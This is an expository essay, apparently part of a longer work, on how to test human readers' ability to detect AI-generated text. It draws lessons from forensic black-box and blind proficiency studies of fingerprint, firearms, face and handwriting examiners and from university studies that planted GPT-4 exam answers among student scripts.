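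Disagreement is still a better warning sign than low confidence, because it doesn't depend on readers knowing their own limits. An institution could detect a problem by comparing readers' answers, without knowing who wrote any of the articles. Among the five experts, Readers 3 and 4 disagreed about five of the 60 articles in the experiment with reworded GPT-4o text, and about 25 in the next experiment, with o1-pro. The other three readers mostly agreed with Reader 4, which would have suggested that Reader 3 was the one struggling. This check works only while some of the readers can still recognise the new model's text, because if it fooled all five in the same way, they would all agree.

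## How forensic science tests its examiners

Forensic examiners also judge where something came from by looking at it. A fingerprint examiner decides whether a mark at a crime scene came from a suspect's finger, and a handwriting examiner decides whether a suspect wrote a letter. Both rely on training and judgement rather than a formula. Courts used fingerprint evidence for about a century before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. In 2004, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong person, and a committee that later reviewed the science recommended such a test.

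### The FBI fingerprint study

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested fingerprint examiners in a black-box study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They scored the examiners' conclusions against known answers without asking how the examiners had reached them. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair contained a latent print, which is a mark left by a finger on an object, and a print taken from a known person. In 520 of the 744 pairs, both prints came from the same finger.

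The researchers wanted the pairs to be hard. For the 224 non-matching pairs, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for fingerprints that resembled the latent prints and chose difficult comparisons from the results. They also included smudged and distorted prints.

Examiners first decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use. If it was, they saw the other print and answered "individualization" (the same finger), "exclusion" (different fingers) or "inconclusive". They had several weeks and could not go back to earlier pairs.

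A false positive here means matching prints from different fingers, which could help convict an innocent person. Examiners made six such errors in 4,083 comparisons, a rate of 0.1% (rough 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.3%). A false negative means ruling out a match between prints from the same finger, which examiners did in 7.5% of comparisons of such pairs.

Five examiners made the six false positives, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative, or wrong exclusion. In a questionnaire, 65% said they did not know of any wrong exclusion they had made since their training. Those who did know of one made neither more nor fewer wrong exclusions in the test than the rest. Examiners with more years of experience were not more accurate.

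No two examiners made the same false positive, and for five of the six fingerprint pairs involved, a large majority of examiners correctly reported no match. A second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught these errors. Examiners more often made the same false negative. If they erred independently, two would wrongly exclude the same matching pair about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimate the actual rate at 0.85%, because some pairs misled many people. A panel of readers has the same weakness when an article lacks all the usual signs of machine-generated text.

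A retest supports this. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), the same research group showed examiners some pairs again. The examiners repeated none of four false positives but 30% of their false negatives. Although four is a very small number, this suggests that most false positives were lapses, while some prints reliably led the same examiner to the same wrong answer.

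The pattern was similar for palm prints. In *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons*, Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2021) tested 226 examiners and found a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%.

### Counting "inconclusive" answers

The 0.1% error rate depends on how the researchers treated inconclusive answers. They counted these answers as comparisons but not as errors, so each one lowered the rate as much as a correct answer would.

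Suppose that two examiners each judge 100 non-matching pairs.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches | 1 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 39 | 95 |
| Correct exclusions | 60 | 4 |
| **Error rate if inconclusive answers count as correct** | 1% | 1% |
| **Error rate if they are left out** | 1.6% | 20% |
| **Error rate if they count as errors** | 40% | 96% |

A and B are equally reliable by the usual method, but when B reached a conclusion about these pairs, it was wrong one time in five.

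Researchers disagree about which method is fair. Some regard an inconclusive answer as a possible error, since the examiner may have missed evidence. Others point out that a smudge may contain too little information for a firm conclusion, in which case "inconclusive" is the right answer.

Luby and Kadane (2025) argue in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* that the pattern of answers can help show whether examiners or pairs cause inconclusive answers. They imagine two studies, each with eight examiners and four pairs, in which a quarter of answers are inconclusive. In one study, two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, so the cause must be the examiners. In the other, all eight examiners answer "inconclusive" on the same pair and reach conclusions on the other three, so the cause must be the pair.

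Real studies fall in between. Luby and Kadane measure how much the share of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and how much it varies from pair to pair. They then attribute part of the inconclusive answers to the examiners:

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + pair variance)

Luby and Kadane calculate a "failure rate" by adding a fraction r of the inconclusive answers to the outright errors. In the imaginary studies, r is 1 when the examiners cause the inconclusive answers and 0 when the pair does. Luby and Kadane also fit a statistical model, since different examiners saw different pairs.

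They applied this method to the FBI fingerprint study and to the bullet comparisons from a firearms study. The failure rates in the table come from the model. The bullet rows cover only examiners who were willing to rule out a gun because of fine differences in the marks on the bullets.

| Pairs | Inconclusive counted as correct | Left out | Counted as errors | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
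| Prints from different fingers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% | 4% |
| Prints from the same finger | 7.5% | 14% | 55% | 11% |
| Bullets from different guns | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% | 51% |
| Bullets from the same gun | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25% | 12% |

The remaining firearms examiners never ruled out a gun on such grounds. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid this unless the examiner has the gun itself. These examiners answered "inconclusive" on nearly every pair of bullets from different guns, and their few firm answers were all false matches. Their false positive rate is therefore 0.4% if inconclusive answers are counted in the total, as is usual, and 100% if they are left out.

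The failure rate is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the pairs chosen as well as the examiners. Adding many unreadable smudges and many perfect prints to a study would raise the variance between pairs and lower r, even if examiners disagreed just as often about the other pairs. The FBI study deliberately included poor prints, which may partly explain why its failure rate for non-matching pairs is much lower than the bullet study's. For matching pairs, the two studies' failure rates are almost the same.

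A simpler solution is to ask for both answers. Luby and Kadane describe a firearms study by Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) in which examiners first had to choose "same source" or "different source" and then said whether they would have reported the pair as inconclusive in a real case. Researchers can then check how often examiners chose correctly on the pairs they would have called inconclusive.

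### Volunteers, easy pairs and being watched

Most examiners in the FBI study were volunteers, and 83% held a professional certificate. If weaker examiners tend to avoid such studies, the published error rates are too low. Ulery and colleagues could not check this, because nobody had a list of all US fingerprint examiners to sample from at random. Certified examiners were about as accurate as the others but reached a conclusion more often.

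Critics have also suspected that the test material is easier than real evidence. This objection applies less to the FBI study than to most, since its non-matching pairs came from searches for lookalikes. A large majority of the examiners who answered a survey agreed that the prints were representative of their casework. Difficulty doesn't explain the false positives well, since the examiners who made them rated only two of the six pairs as difficult.

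The kind of print mattered more. All six false positives involved just five latent prints, four of them from galvanized metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and grey powder, which often left the ridges light instead of dark. Only 18% of the latent prints in non-matching pairs were of this kind. The false positive rate would probably have been even lower without these prints and higher with a larger share of them.

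Luby and Kadane also doubt the 0.1% figure because error rates on other tasks are much higher. People make mistakes about 7% of the time on CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, and estimates for radiologists' diagnoses are often 2–4%. Luby and Kadane write that one error in a thousand is so low as to "strain credibility". The comparison is not quite fair, because someone solving a CAPTCHA has to answer, while the fingerprint examiners declined to reach a conclusion in 52% of cases, counting the latent prints they rejected as unusable.

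The test may have caused that reluctance. The examiners knew they were in a study, and Luby and Kadane think they probably understood that a low false positive rate would help their profession in court. This could have made them more cautious than in real cases, where many work for police departments and may feel some pressure to find a match. But examiners may also take less care in an experiment, because nobody goes to prison if they make a mistake. Luby and Kadane do not claim to know which effect is stronger. To find out, researchers would have to test examiners who don't know they are being tested.

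### Proficiency tests

A black-box study estimates the error rate of a profession, while a proficiency test checks a working examiner or laboratory on samples whose origin the tester knows. According to a 2019 webinar by Robin Mejia, a forensic statistics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, forensic laboratories mostly buy these tests from commercial suppliers. Examiners know they are being tested, and the test covers one step of the work, such as the comparison, but not the evidence handling before it or the report after it.

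Koehler (2013), in *Proficiency tests to estimate error rates in the forensic sciences*, argues that forensic scientists should design some proficiency tests specifically to give courts a first estimate of how often examiners err. Koehler writes that jurors can't rationally weigh a reported match without some idea of how often false positives occur.

The FBI study's results show why. Examiners declared a match for about 61% of the matching pairs and 0.15% of the non-matching ones, so a reported match was about 400 times as likely if the prints came from the same finger as if they came from different fingers. If the false positive rate were 3%, it would be only about 20 times as likely. The evidence would be far weaker, but the examiner would sound just as sure in court.

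Such tests measure a profession's error rates better than an individual's. Examiners in the FBI study each judged an average of 33 non-matching pairs. By the rule of three, someone who made no false positives on 33 pairs could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 9%. So Ulery and colleagues did not try to rank examiners by false positives. They could measure other aspects of skill, such as how often an examiner reached a conclusion, and found that these were largely independent of one another. They suggest that laboratories use such tests to decide what training examiners need and to pair examiners with different strengths, instead of only passing or failing them.

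### Twenty-one planted cases

In a blind proficiency test, examiners receive the test as part of their ordinary work, without knowing it is a test. Ulery and colleagues considered this ideal but impractical for a study across many laboratories, because laboratories handle physical evidence and follow different procedures.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute has shown that a single laboratory can run a blind testing program. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Dutch police sent the institute 21 invented cases in 2015 and 2016. A police officer fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols, nearly all of them Glocks, and divided the spent cartridge cases into 21 sets. To make them look like real evidence, the police corroded some with salt water and drove a vehicle over others. They presented eight sets as coming from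 the Caribbean islands of Bonaire and St. Maarten, which have ties to the Netherlands, and prepared fake invoices for the St. Maarten sets.

The institute's examiners had to work out how many guns had fired each set of cartridge cases and which ones came from the same gun. They knew tests would arrive, but not when, from whom or how many. After each case, real or invented, they recorded whether they thought it was a test.

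| Examiner's belief | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| It was a test | 3 | 8 |
| It was a real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

The examiners recognised only three of the 21 tests. They believed that seven of the others, all supposedly from the Caribbean, were real cases, and they were unsure about the rest. They also could not tell whether nearly half of the real cases were genuine. Announcing the programme thus made examiners slightly wary of every case. This is not the same as being unaware of the tests, but the examiners probably behaved more normally than they would have in an open test.

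The examiners recognised three tests because all three contained cartridge cases from several guns of the same type, which rarely happens in real cases. This is a problem for test designers, who need such sets because an examiner can only make a false match if the evidence includes similar marks from different guns.

The examiners reached 53 conclusions and made no errors. Kerkhoff and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could still be as high as 6.8%. The upper limit for false matches is higher, about 15% by the same method, because only 22 of the conclusions concerned cartridge cases from different guns. The result also reflects the laboratory's performance rather than any one person's, since at least two examiners worked on every case and could correct each other.

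Kerkhoff and colleagues write that blind tests give examiners feedback that casework can't. They describe organising the tests as time-consuming and costly but feasible on a moderate scale. Before starting the study, they announced it in a journal and committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

### How the share of matches shifts errors

The FBI study's examiners were right in 99.8% of the matches they declared, but 59% of the comparisons behind that figure involved matching pairs. If only one comparison in 100 did, about 81% of declared matches would be correct at the same error rates. In practice, few comparisons are true matches when a computer search returns a list of lookalikes.

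The share of matches can also change the error rates themselves. People more often miss things they rarely encounter, such as weapons in luggage scans. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In Growns and Kukucka's *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (2021), 287 people each judged 100 pairs of fingerprints. Depending on the participant, 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs matched. Half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right.

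Participants missed more matches when matches were rare, and wrongly declared more non-matches to be matches when non-matches were rare. Both effects appeared only among participants who received feedback, presumably because the others could not tell how common matches were.

The participants' ability to tell the prints apart (d′) changed little, while their willingness to say "match" changed much more. An examiner with a d′ of 2 and no bias would miss 16% of matches and wrongly declare 16% of non-matches to be matches. If matches became rare and the examiner raised the criterion for saying "match" by half a standard deviation, misses would rise to 31% and false positives would fall to 7%. The examiner's skill would be the same in both settings, but either pair of error rates would be misleading if applied to the other setting.

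Some of this shift is sensible, because the best criterion depends on how common matches are. But a study with an even mix of matches and non-matches does not predict which errors the same people will make when the mix is different. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photographs for fake identity documents, participants made more errors on whichever type was rarer, even at a ratio of 80 to 20. At real checkpoints, probably fewer than 1% of travellers carry a fake, so the researchers think laboratory results underestimate how many fakes people would miss.

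It is unclear how strongly the effect influences working forensic examiners. In the fingerprint experiment, the effect occurred only with feedback, and working examiners get little of it. But they may learn from other sources that the police usually send them the right suspect. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* (2023) acknowledges that researchers know little about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

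An uneven mix of matching and non-matching pairs can also make an expert look worse than a novice. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of pairs match, so a novice who always answers "same" may score higher than a competent but cautious examiner.

### Faces, and whether expertise carries over

The studies described so far measured examiners' accuracy but did not compare them with other people. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared five groups on the same test. Participants rated 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale for how strongly each pair seemed to show the same person or two different people. The researchers chose pairs that had been very difficult for earlier participants and software.

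Two of the groups were professionals who compare faces. Examiners make slow, rigorous comparisons for use in court, and reviewers make quicker judgements to help investigations. A third group, superrecognizers, had an unusual talent for faces but no formal training. The other two groups were fingerprint examiners, who are forensic experts in a different field, and students.

Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person gives a higher "same person" rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC equals the expected score on a forced-choice test, so it can be converted to an approximate d′.

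| Group | Number | Median AUC | Approximate d′ | Share who beat 95% of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 2.1 | 53% |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 5% |

Fingerprint examiners compare patterns for a living, but they were far worse than the face specialists at comparing faces, and only a little better than students. Even that small advantage may not come from their training, because they had three months and could use image software, while students took the test in one sitting. Expertise in comparing one kind of material therefore seems to carry over little to other kinds. This fits the evidence that professional editors and lecturers do not necessarily recognise AI-generated text.

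The superrecognizers' good results suggest that some people can be highly accurate without training. The differences between the three groups of face specialists were not statistically significant, although with only 13 superrecognizers the study could have missed a real difference. Laboratories may also hire people who already have a talent for faces, so the examiners' scores do not show how much their training contributed.

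The groups' scores overlapped widely. Each group of specialists included at least one person who did worse than the typical student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. But only eight pairs showed different people, so someone who judged all eight correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 31% on such pairs.

Averaging people's ratings raised accuracy in every group. The average rating of four face examiners, or of three superrecognizers, typically separated the pairs perfectly. The weaker groups gained more. The average of ten fingerprint examiners typically reached 0.97, which is better than one typical face examiner, but the average of ten students reached only 0.88, which is worse.

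Face examiners were also careful with their strongest answers, saying that the evidence strongly supported "same person" for only 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. As a whole, the professional groups used the ends of the scale less often than the superrecognizers and students did. Phillips and colleagues suggest that forensic training of any kind may teach people to avoid high-confidence errors. If so, caution may carry over between kinds of evidence better than accuracy does.

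### Handwriting

Handwriting is the forensic evidence most similar to prose. A fingerprint hardly changes, but a person's handwriting varies with mood, health, pen and purpose, and people can alter it deliberately. An examiner must decide whether the differences between two samples are larger than one writer would normally produce.

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, used much the same method as the FBI fingerprint study. They gave 86 examiners up to 100 comparisons each, drawn from a pool of 180, over about ten months. Each comparison paired one piece of writing by an unknown person, usually about half a page, with up to five samples by a known writer. For the non-matching comparisons, they looked for writers with similar handwriting and left out the easy ones. Ten of the comparisons came from pairs of twins.

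Examiners could choose one of five answers.

| Answer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| The known writer wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably did not write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Did not write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The handwriting examiners had a false positive rate of 3.1%, about 20 times that of the fingerprint examiners. Their rate rose to 8.7% when the writers were twins. They were about 17 times as likely to conclude firmly that the same person wrote two samples when this was true as when it was false. The equivalent figure for fingerprints was about 400.

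Nearly half of the examiners made at least one false positive, but eight of them accounted for 61 of the 114 in total. One of the examiners with the most false positives rarely gave a qualified answer such as "probably", and had unusually high shares of both correct answers and errors. Three others never gave a firm answer. A single accuracy figure would not show how much examiners differed in their willingness to give firm answers.

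Examiners rated most of the comparisons that led to false positives as easy or very easy. On one pair of twins, they wrongly declared a match 23 times, including repeat attempts, and rated the comparison easy or very easy 19 of those times.

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected that the 3.1% figure makes examiners look better than they are. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises it to 3.6%. Adding the wrong "probably wrote it" answers raises it to 8.2%, and counting only examiners who completed every comparison raises it to 9.1%. Kukucka argues that a wrong "probably" also harms an innocent person, because it influences jurors as much as a firm conclusion does.

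In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues disputed the evidence about jurors and argued that no single number can describe the results. They also corrected the 8.2% to 9.3%. Their published percentages support the correction, since 4.8% of the 3,713 judgements of different writers is about 178 wrong "probably" answers, not the 147 that Kukucka counted. They rejected Kukucka's claim that examiners had skipped comparisons they did not like, because examiners could not choose which ones to complete.

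Kukucka also called the test conditions relatively ideal, citing a 2014 review in which Haber and Haber criticised 13 fingerprint experiments. *In response to Haber and Haber* (2014), by the FBI study's researchers, had already contested that review. Hicklin and colleagues point out that the handwriting study was in some ways harder than casework, because examiners worked from digital images instead of originals and had to distinguish writers chosen to be similar.

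The dispute is mostly about how the number will be used. A court assessing the evidence behind a firm conclusion needs the 3.1%. But if an institution would act on "probably" as readily as on a firm answer, the 9.3% is closer to the risk an innocent person faces.

The kind of training mattered more than length of experience, which showed no clear association with performance. The 63 examiners who had at least two years of formal, supervised training, and had not testified in court before completing it, gave firm answers 35% of the time, while the other 23 did so 60% of the time. The less formally trained group gave both right and wrong firm answers more often, but their firm matches were correct 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the more formally trained group. The five examiners with the highest false positive rates were all in the less formally trained group. Formal training seems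 to have mainly taught examiners when not to give a firm answer, though people who choose longer training may already be more cautious.

More than 30 examiners judged each set, so Hicklin and colleagues could also check whether the majority was right. No answer chosen by more than half of the examiners was wrong. But the examiners reached a majority on only 41% of the sets by different writers, and the majority answer was almost always "probably did not write it" rather than a firm exclusion.

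## What a sound test of expert readers would require

AI-text detection has had a test similar to the Dutch firearms programme, in which police slipped invented cases into ordinary casework. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues created accounts for 33 invented students at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 and submitted exam answers by GPT-4 in the students' names.

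The exams were five take-home online papers in a psychology degree. Three papers asked for four answers of up to 200 words each, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt and submitted its answers almost unedited, apart from stray reference lists and heading formatting. These 63 scripts went to the markers alongside 1,134 from real students. The markers were academic staff and trained doctoral students who did not know about the study. The university did not allow AI in these exams, and it told markers to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, strayed from what the module taught, or cited sources that did not fit the claims.

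Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. The AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher on average than the students' scripts, and only 16% of students beat the median AI mark in their module. The one exception was a final-year module, where three AI essays scored near the bottom of the range.

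The study is good evidence that markers rarely report AI text in ordinary work, but weak evidence about whether they can recognise it. Scarfe and colleagues do not report how many real scripts the markers flagged, and they think students had used AI for some of them, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Without it, a 6% hit rate is compatible with very different levels of skill. If markers also flagged 6% of the human scripts, they could not tell the two apart. If they flagged only 0.5%, their d′ was about 1.05, the same as that of a reader with 70% hits and 30% false alarms. Markers may also have kept some suspicions to themselves. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that academics hesitate to flag a script partly because they can't easily verify that a chatbot wrote it.

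Later tests of this kind have been smaller. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) submitted two sets of AI solutions to each of two take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich, alongside 134 student submissions for the first exam and 122 for the second. They first removed obvious AI habits such as repeated problem statements and excess headings. The grader of one of the eight exercises became suspicious. The other graders said they could not distinguish the AI solutions from students' work, even after learning which solutions were AI-generated. Newton reports in Forbes that researchers in South Carolina enrolled ChatGPT in an online master's course in health administration for most of a semester, and nobody noticed.

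These studies measured how well AI-generated work passes through a university. A test of readers would also have to include texts known to be written by people and count how often readers flagged them as machine-generated.

### Knowing who wrote each text

Texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are the easiest to certify as human, and Cheng and colleagues chose their 30 articles for this reason. But readers can often date older texts from the events and sources they mention, and a reader who works out that a text is from 2015 also knows that no chatbot wrote it. People's vocabulary has also changed since 2022, so a reader who never wrongly flags an essay from 2015 may still wrongly flag one from 2026.

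A test therefore needs some recent human writing, which is harder to verify as human. *DoPE* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessments in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Some of them may not have used it to write the text, but researchers can no longer assume that coursework is human-written. Professional writing is only somewhat safer. Russell and colleagues' human articles included one about the hippo Moo Deng, who became famous in 2024, so researchers have to trust the magazine that a person wrote it.

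Asking writers whether they used an LLM does not reliably establish who wrote a text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recorded keystrokes and pasting while people filled in a paid survey. Everyone recruited through the platform Prolific denied using an LLM, but the records suggested that 8% of them had used one in the basic version of the survey. On Mechanical Turk, another platform, the share was 83.7%. These figures are estimates, since the study had no proof of who wrote what.

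Researchers also cannot safely remove suspicious texts by eye. In *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on reasoning, the researchers screened answers from people who were not supposed to use AI and flagged 69 for signs such as implausibly fluent prose and typographic quotation marks. In a detection test, that procedure would discard the human texts that readers are most likely to mistake for AI output, making false alarms look rarer than they are.

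The remaining option is to supervise volunteers as they write on computers that have no internet access and log every keystroke. These precautions are justified because wrong labels distort the results. If one of 300 supposedly human texts is AI-generated, a perfect reader will flag it, and the test will count this as a false alarm.

### What readers know and what they can compare

Readers who know that half the texts in a test are AI-generated can use that to correct their verdicts. After ten "human" verdicts in a row, they will look harder at the next text. Teachers and editors don't know what share of the texts they read is AI-generated, so a test should not reveal it.

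The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* met this requirement. Its 43 markers graded student scripts in batches of eight and named any they suspected of being AI-generated, without knowing that each batch contained three AI scripts. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, instead told markers beforehand that AI had modified some of the work.

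The base rate of AI texts should also vary, perhaps from 5% in some batches to 50% in others. If it stays fixed, readers may work it out, and researchers can't see whether readers' error rates shift with the base rate, as the fingerprint novices' did in Growns and Kukucka's experiment. Using 5% throughout would be realistic, but a set with 300 human texts would then contain only about 16 AI texts, and a reader who caught 14 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from 62% to 98%.

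Many studies let readers compare a human text with a machine-written or machine-altered counterpart. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that teachers picked the ChatGPT essay from a pair about 70% of the time, and students 62%. Both groups would probably score lower on single essays. The markers tested by Kofinas and colleagues could also make comparisons, though less obviously. Their 21 scripts included nine by students, the same nine with sections altered by ChatGPT, and three written entirely by ChatGPT, so they could compare an original with its altered copy.

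Matched texts are still useful because they stop readers from relying on the topic. Cheng and colleagues kept this advantage without letting readers compare versions. They made five versions of each article's introduction and gave each reader only one, chosen at random.

### Whose writing, and how much of it is AI

A reader's error rate on newspaper articles is a poor guide to their error rate on school essays, so a test should cover the kinds of text the reader will judge. Jabarian and Imas's test of detection software is a model for this, with 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Among studies of human readers, the Open University's had the widest range, with 17 types of question in 17 subjects. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that markers found AI answers easier to detect in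 subjects that call for critical thinking and harder to detect in descriptive tasks. The same readers should also judge both short and long texts.

The choice of human writers matters as much as the choice of genres. According to NCFE, the features that markers learned to associate with AI also appeared in real students' answers, particularly those of weaker students. Second-language writers may face a similar risk of false alarms. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites evidence that some detection software is biased against them, but the experiments on human readers have not compared false alarms on native and second-language writing. Including a few second-language writers in a larger set would not be enough. If they wrote 30 of 300 human texts, a reader could flag none of the 30 and still have an underlying false alarm rate of up to about 10% on such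 writing.

Texts that combine human and AI work need separate treatment. For versions between fully human and fully AI, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o check an introduction's spelling and punctuation, rework its sentences for readability, or write a new introduction from a person's bullet points. Whether flagging such a text is a hit or a false alarm depends on which kinds of AI help the institution allows.

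The safest approach is to calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate only from texts that are entirely AI-generated or entirely human. For texts in between, researchers can report the share that readers flagged at each level of editing, and an institution can then apply its own rule to those figures. Kofinas and colleagues instead counted any script containing some AI text as AI. Their four pairs of markers classified 33% to 86% of the 21 scripts correctly, but calling every script AI would have scored 57%, because 12 contained some AI text.

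### Scoring "unsure"

Readers should be able to say that they are unsure, because in practice they can decline to accuse anyone. But researchers have to decide how to score that answer before they see the results. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, many readers answered that a fully human or fully AI introduction was a mixture of the two, and the researchers published error rates for three ways of counting those answers.

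| Treatment of "mixed" answers | Human texts judged wrongly | AI texts judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 of 18 (72%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Counted as correct | 13 of 30 (43%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Counted as errors | 25 of 30 (83%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

The readers did badly by every scoring method, but a less scrupulous team could have published only the result that suited its argument. Forensic scientists have the same dispute over how to score inconclusive answers.

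A test on text could reasonably score "unsure" by its consequences. An "unsure" about a human text should not count as a false alarm, because it leads to no accusation, but an "unsure" about an AI text should count as a miss, because the text goes undetected. This rule alone would reward a reader who answers "unsure" on every difficult text, so the test should also report how often the reader reached a verdict and, as one of the firearms studies did, ask for a best guess after every "unsure".

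### How many texts and how many readers

Suppose an institution wants to be 95% confident that a reader wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human texts. By the rule of three, the reader must judge about 300 human texts without wrongly flagging any. The exact number is 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

Many good readers would fail this standard. A reader whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 texts without a mistake. Allowing a few errors over a larger number of texts would make the test fairer.

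| False alarms allowed | Human texts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | almost 100% | 82% |

So a test of 299 texts can identify an exceptional reader, but failing it doesn't show that someone is unsafe. The table also shows that one mislabelled text can make a perfect reader fail the first test, because correctly flagging it counts as an error. Measuring the hit rate takes fewer texts, because it doesn't have to be almost perfect. With 100 AI texts, a hit rate near 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

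These numbers apply to one reader. A panel needs its own test, because its false alarm rate depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If five people each judge 60 different human texts, they produce 300 judgements but no panel verdicts. To show that their majority vote wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human texts, all five must judge the same 299 texts, which takes 1,495 readings. The result applies only to those five people and may not hold if one of them is replaced.

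Testing a claim about a population, such as frequent LLM users, requires many readers more than it requires many texts per reader. Suppose that readers are right 80% of the time on average, and that their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher collecting 3,000 judgements could give 300 texts each to 10 people, and would know the population's average to within about 6 points. Giving 30 texts each to 100 people would reduce that margin to about 2.5 points. Estimating what share of the population is highly skilled is harder. If the true share is a third, it takes about 85 readers to measure it to within 10 points, and each must read enough texts to show whether they are skilled. Researchers must also report results for everyone they tested, including those who fail.

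The Open University's study used 59 questions with five student scripts in each batch, giving 295 student scripts before the markers' training and 295 after it. That is enough to estimate the false alarm rate for the markers as a group, but five student scripts per batch are far too few to estimate the rate for an individual marker.

### Why a score should expire

A reader's hit rate applies only to the models tested, so an ideal test would include at least one model released after the reader last practised. Regular use of a chatbot counts as practice. Russell and colleagues met this requirement with o1-pro, but Milička and colleagues did not, because they used one version of GPT-4o throughout.

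If an institution had certified Reader 3 after Russell and colleagues' second experiment, the certificate would have been worthless by the fourth. Geng and Poibeau make a similar point about software, arguing that a benchmark built with GPT-2 is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on current models. A reader's score should therefore be reported with the test date and the models used, and should expire when a new model comes into wide use.

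Rechecking a reader's hit rate on the new model would take about three hours, if the reader judged 30 of its texts at the pace of Russell and colleagues' readers. A reader who normally catches 90% of AI texts, and whose skill has held up, will miss seven or more of the 30 only about 3% of the time, whereas Reader 3 missed 25. A reader whose hit rate has fallen to 60% will miss at least seven about 98% of the time.

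The false alarm rate takes longer to re-measure, and it can also change, as Reader 1's did in Russell and colleagues' last experiment. Institutions should keep adding texts certified as human-written to each reader's record and give the recent ones more weight.

### Cost, stakes and mixed authorship

An obvious objection to such a test is its cost. Reading 299 human and 100 AI texts would take 33 to 50 hours and cost about $1,100 at the average of $2.82 an article that Russell and colleagues paid. The fairer test with 1,940 human texts would cost about $5,500 for those texts alone. But a single school would not need to pay for all of this, because a shared supplier could certify the texts once and test readers from many institutions, as commercial suppliers do for forensic laboratories. Errors also do harm. *DoPE* cites Vanderbilt University's estimate that a 1% false positive rate on 75,000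 papers a year would produce about 750 wrongful accusations. A reader with no false alarms in 100 human texts could still have a false positive rate of 3%, which would produce about 2,250 wrongful accusations on the same number of papers.

Another objection is that people behave differently when nothing is at stake. The evidence supports this, and the effect can go either way. Markers at the University of Reading were busy with ordinary work and flagged almost nothing. The Open University's markers knew they were looking for AI. After a short training course, they began to see its supposed signs everywhere, and they caught many more AI scripts but also wrongly flagged many more students.

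Testing the same readers both openly and blind would measure how much this objection matters. The open test would show how well they can tell the texts apart, and the blind test would show what they report in practice. Scarfe and colleagues' method could supply the blind test if the invented students also submitted scripts that volunteers had written under supervision. Because the students are invented, no real student would be accused over a planted script.

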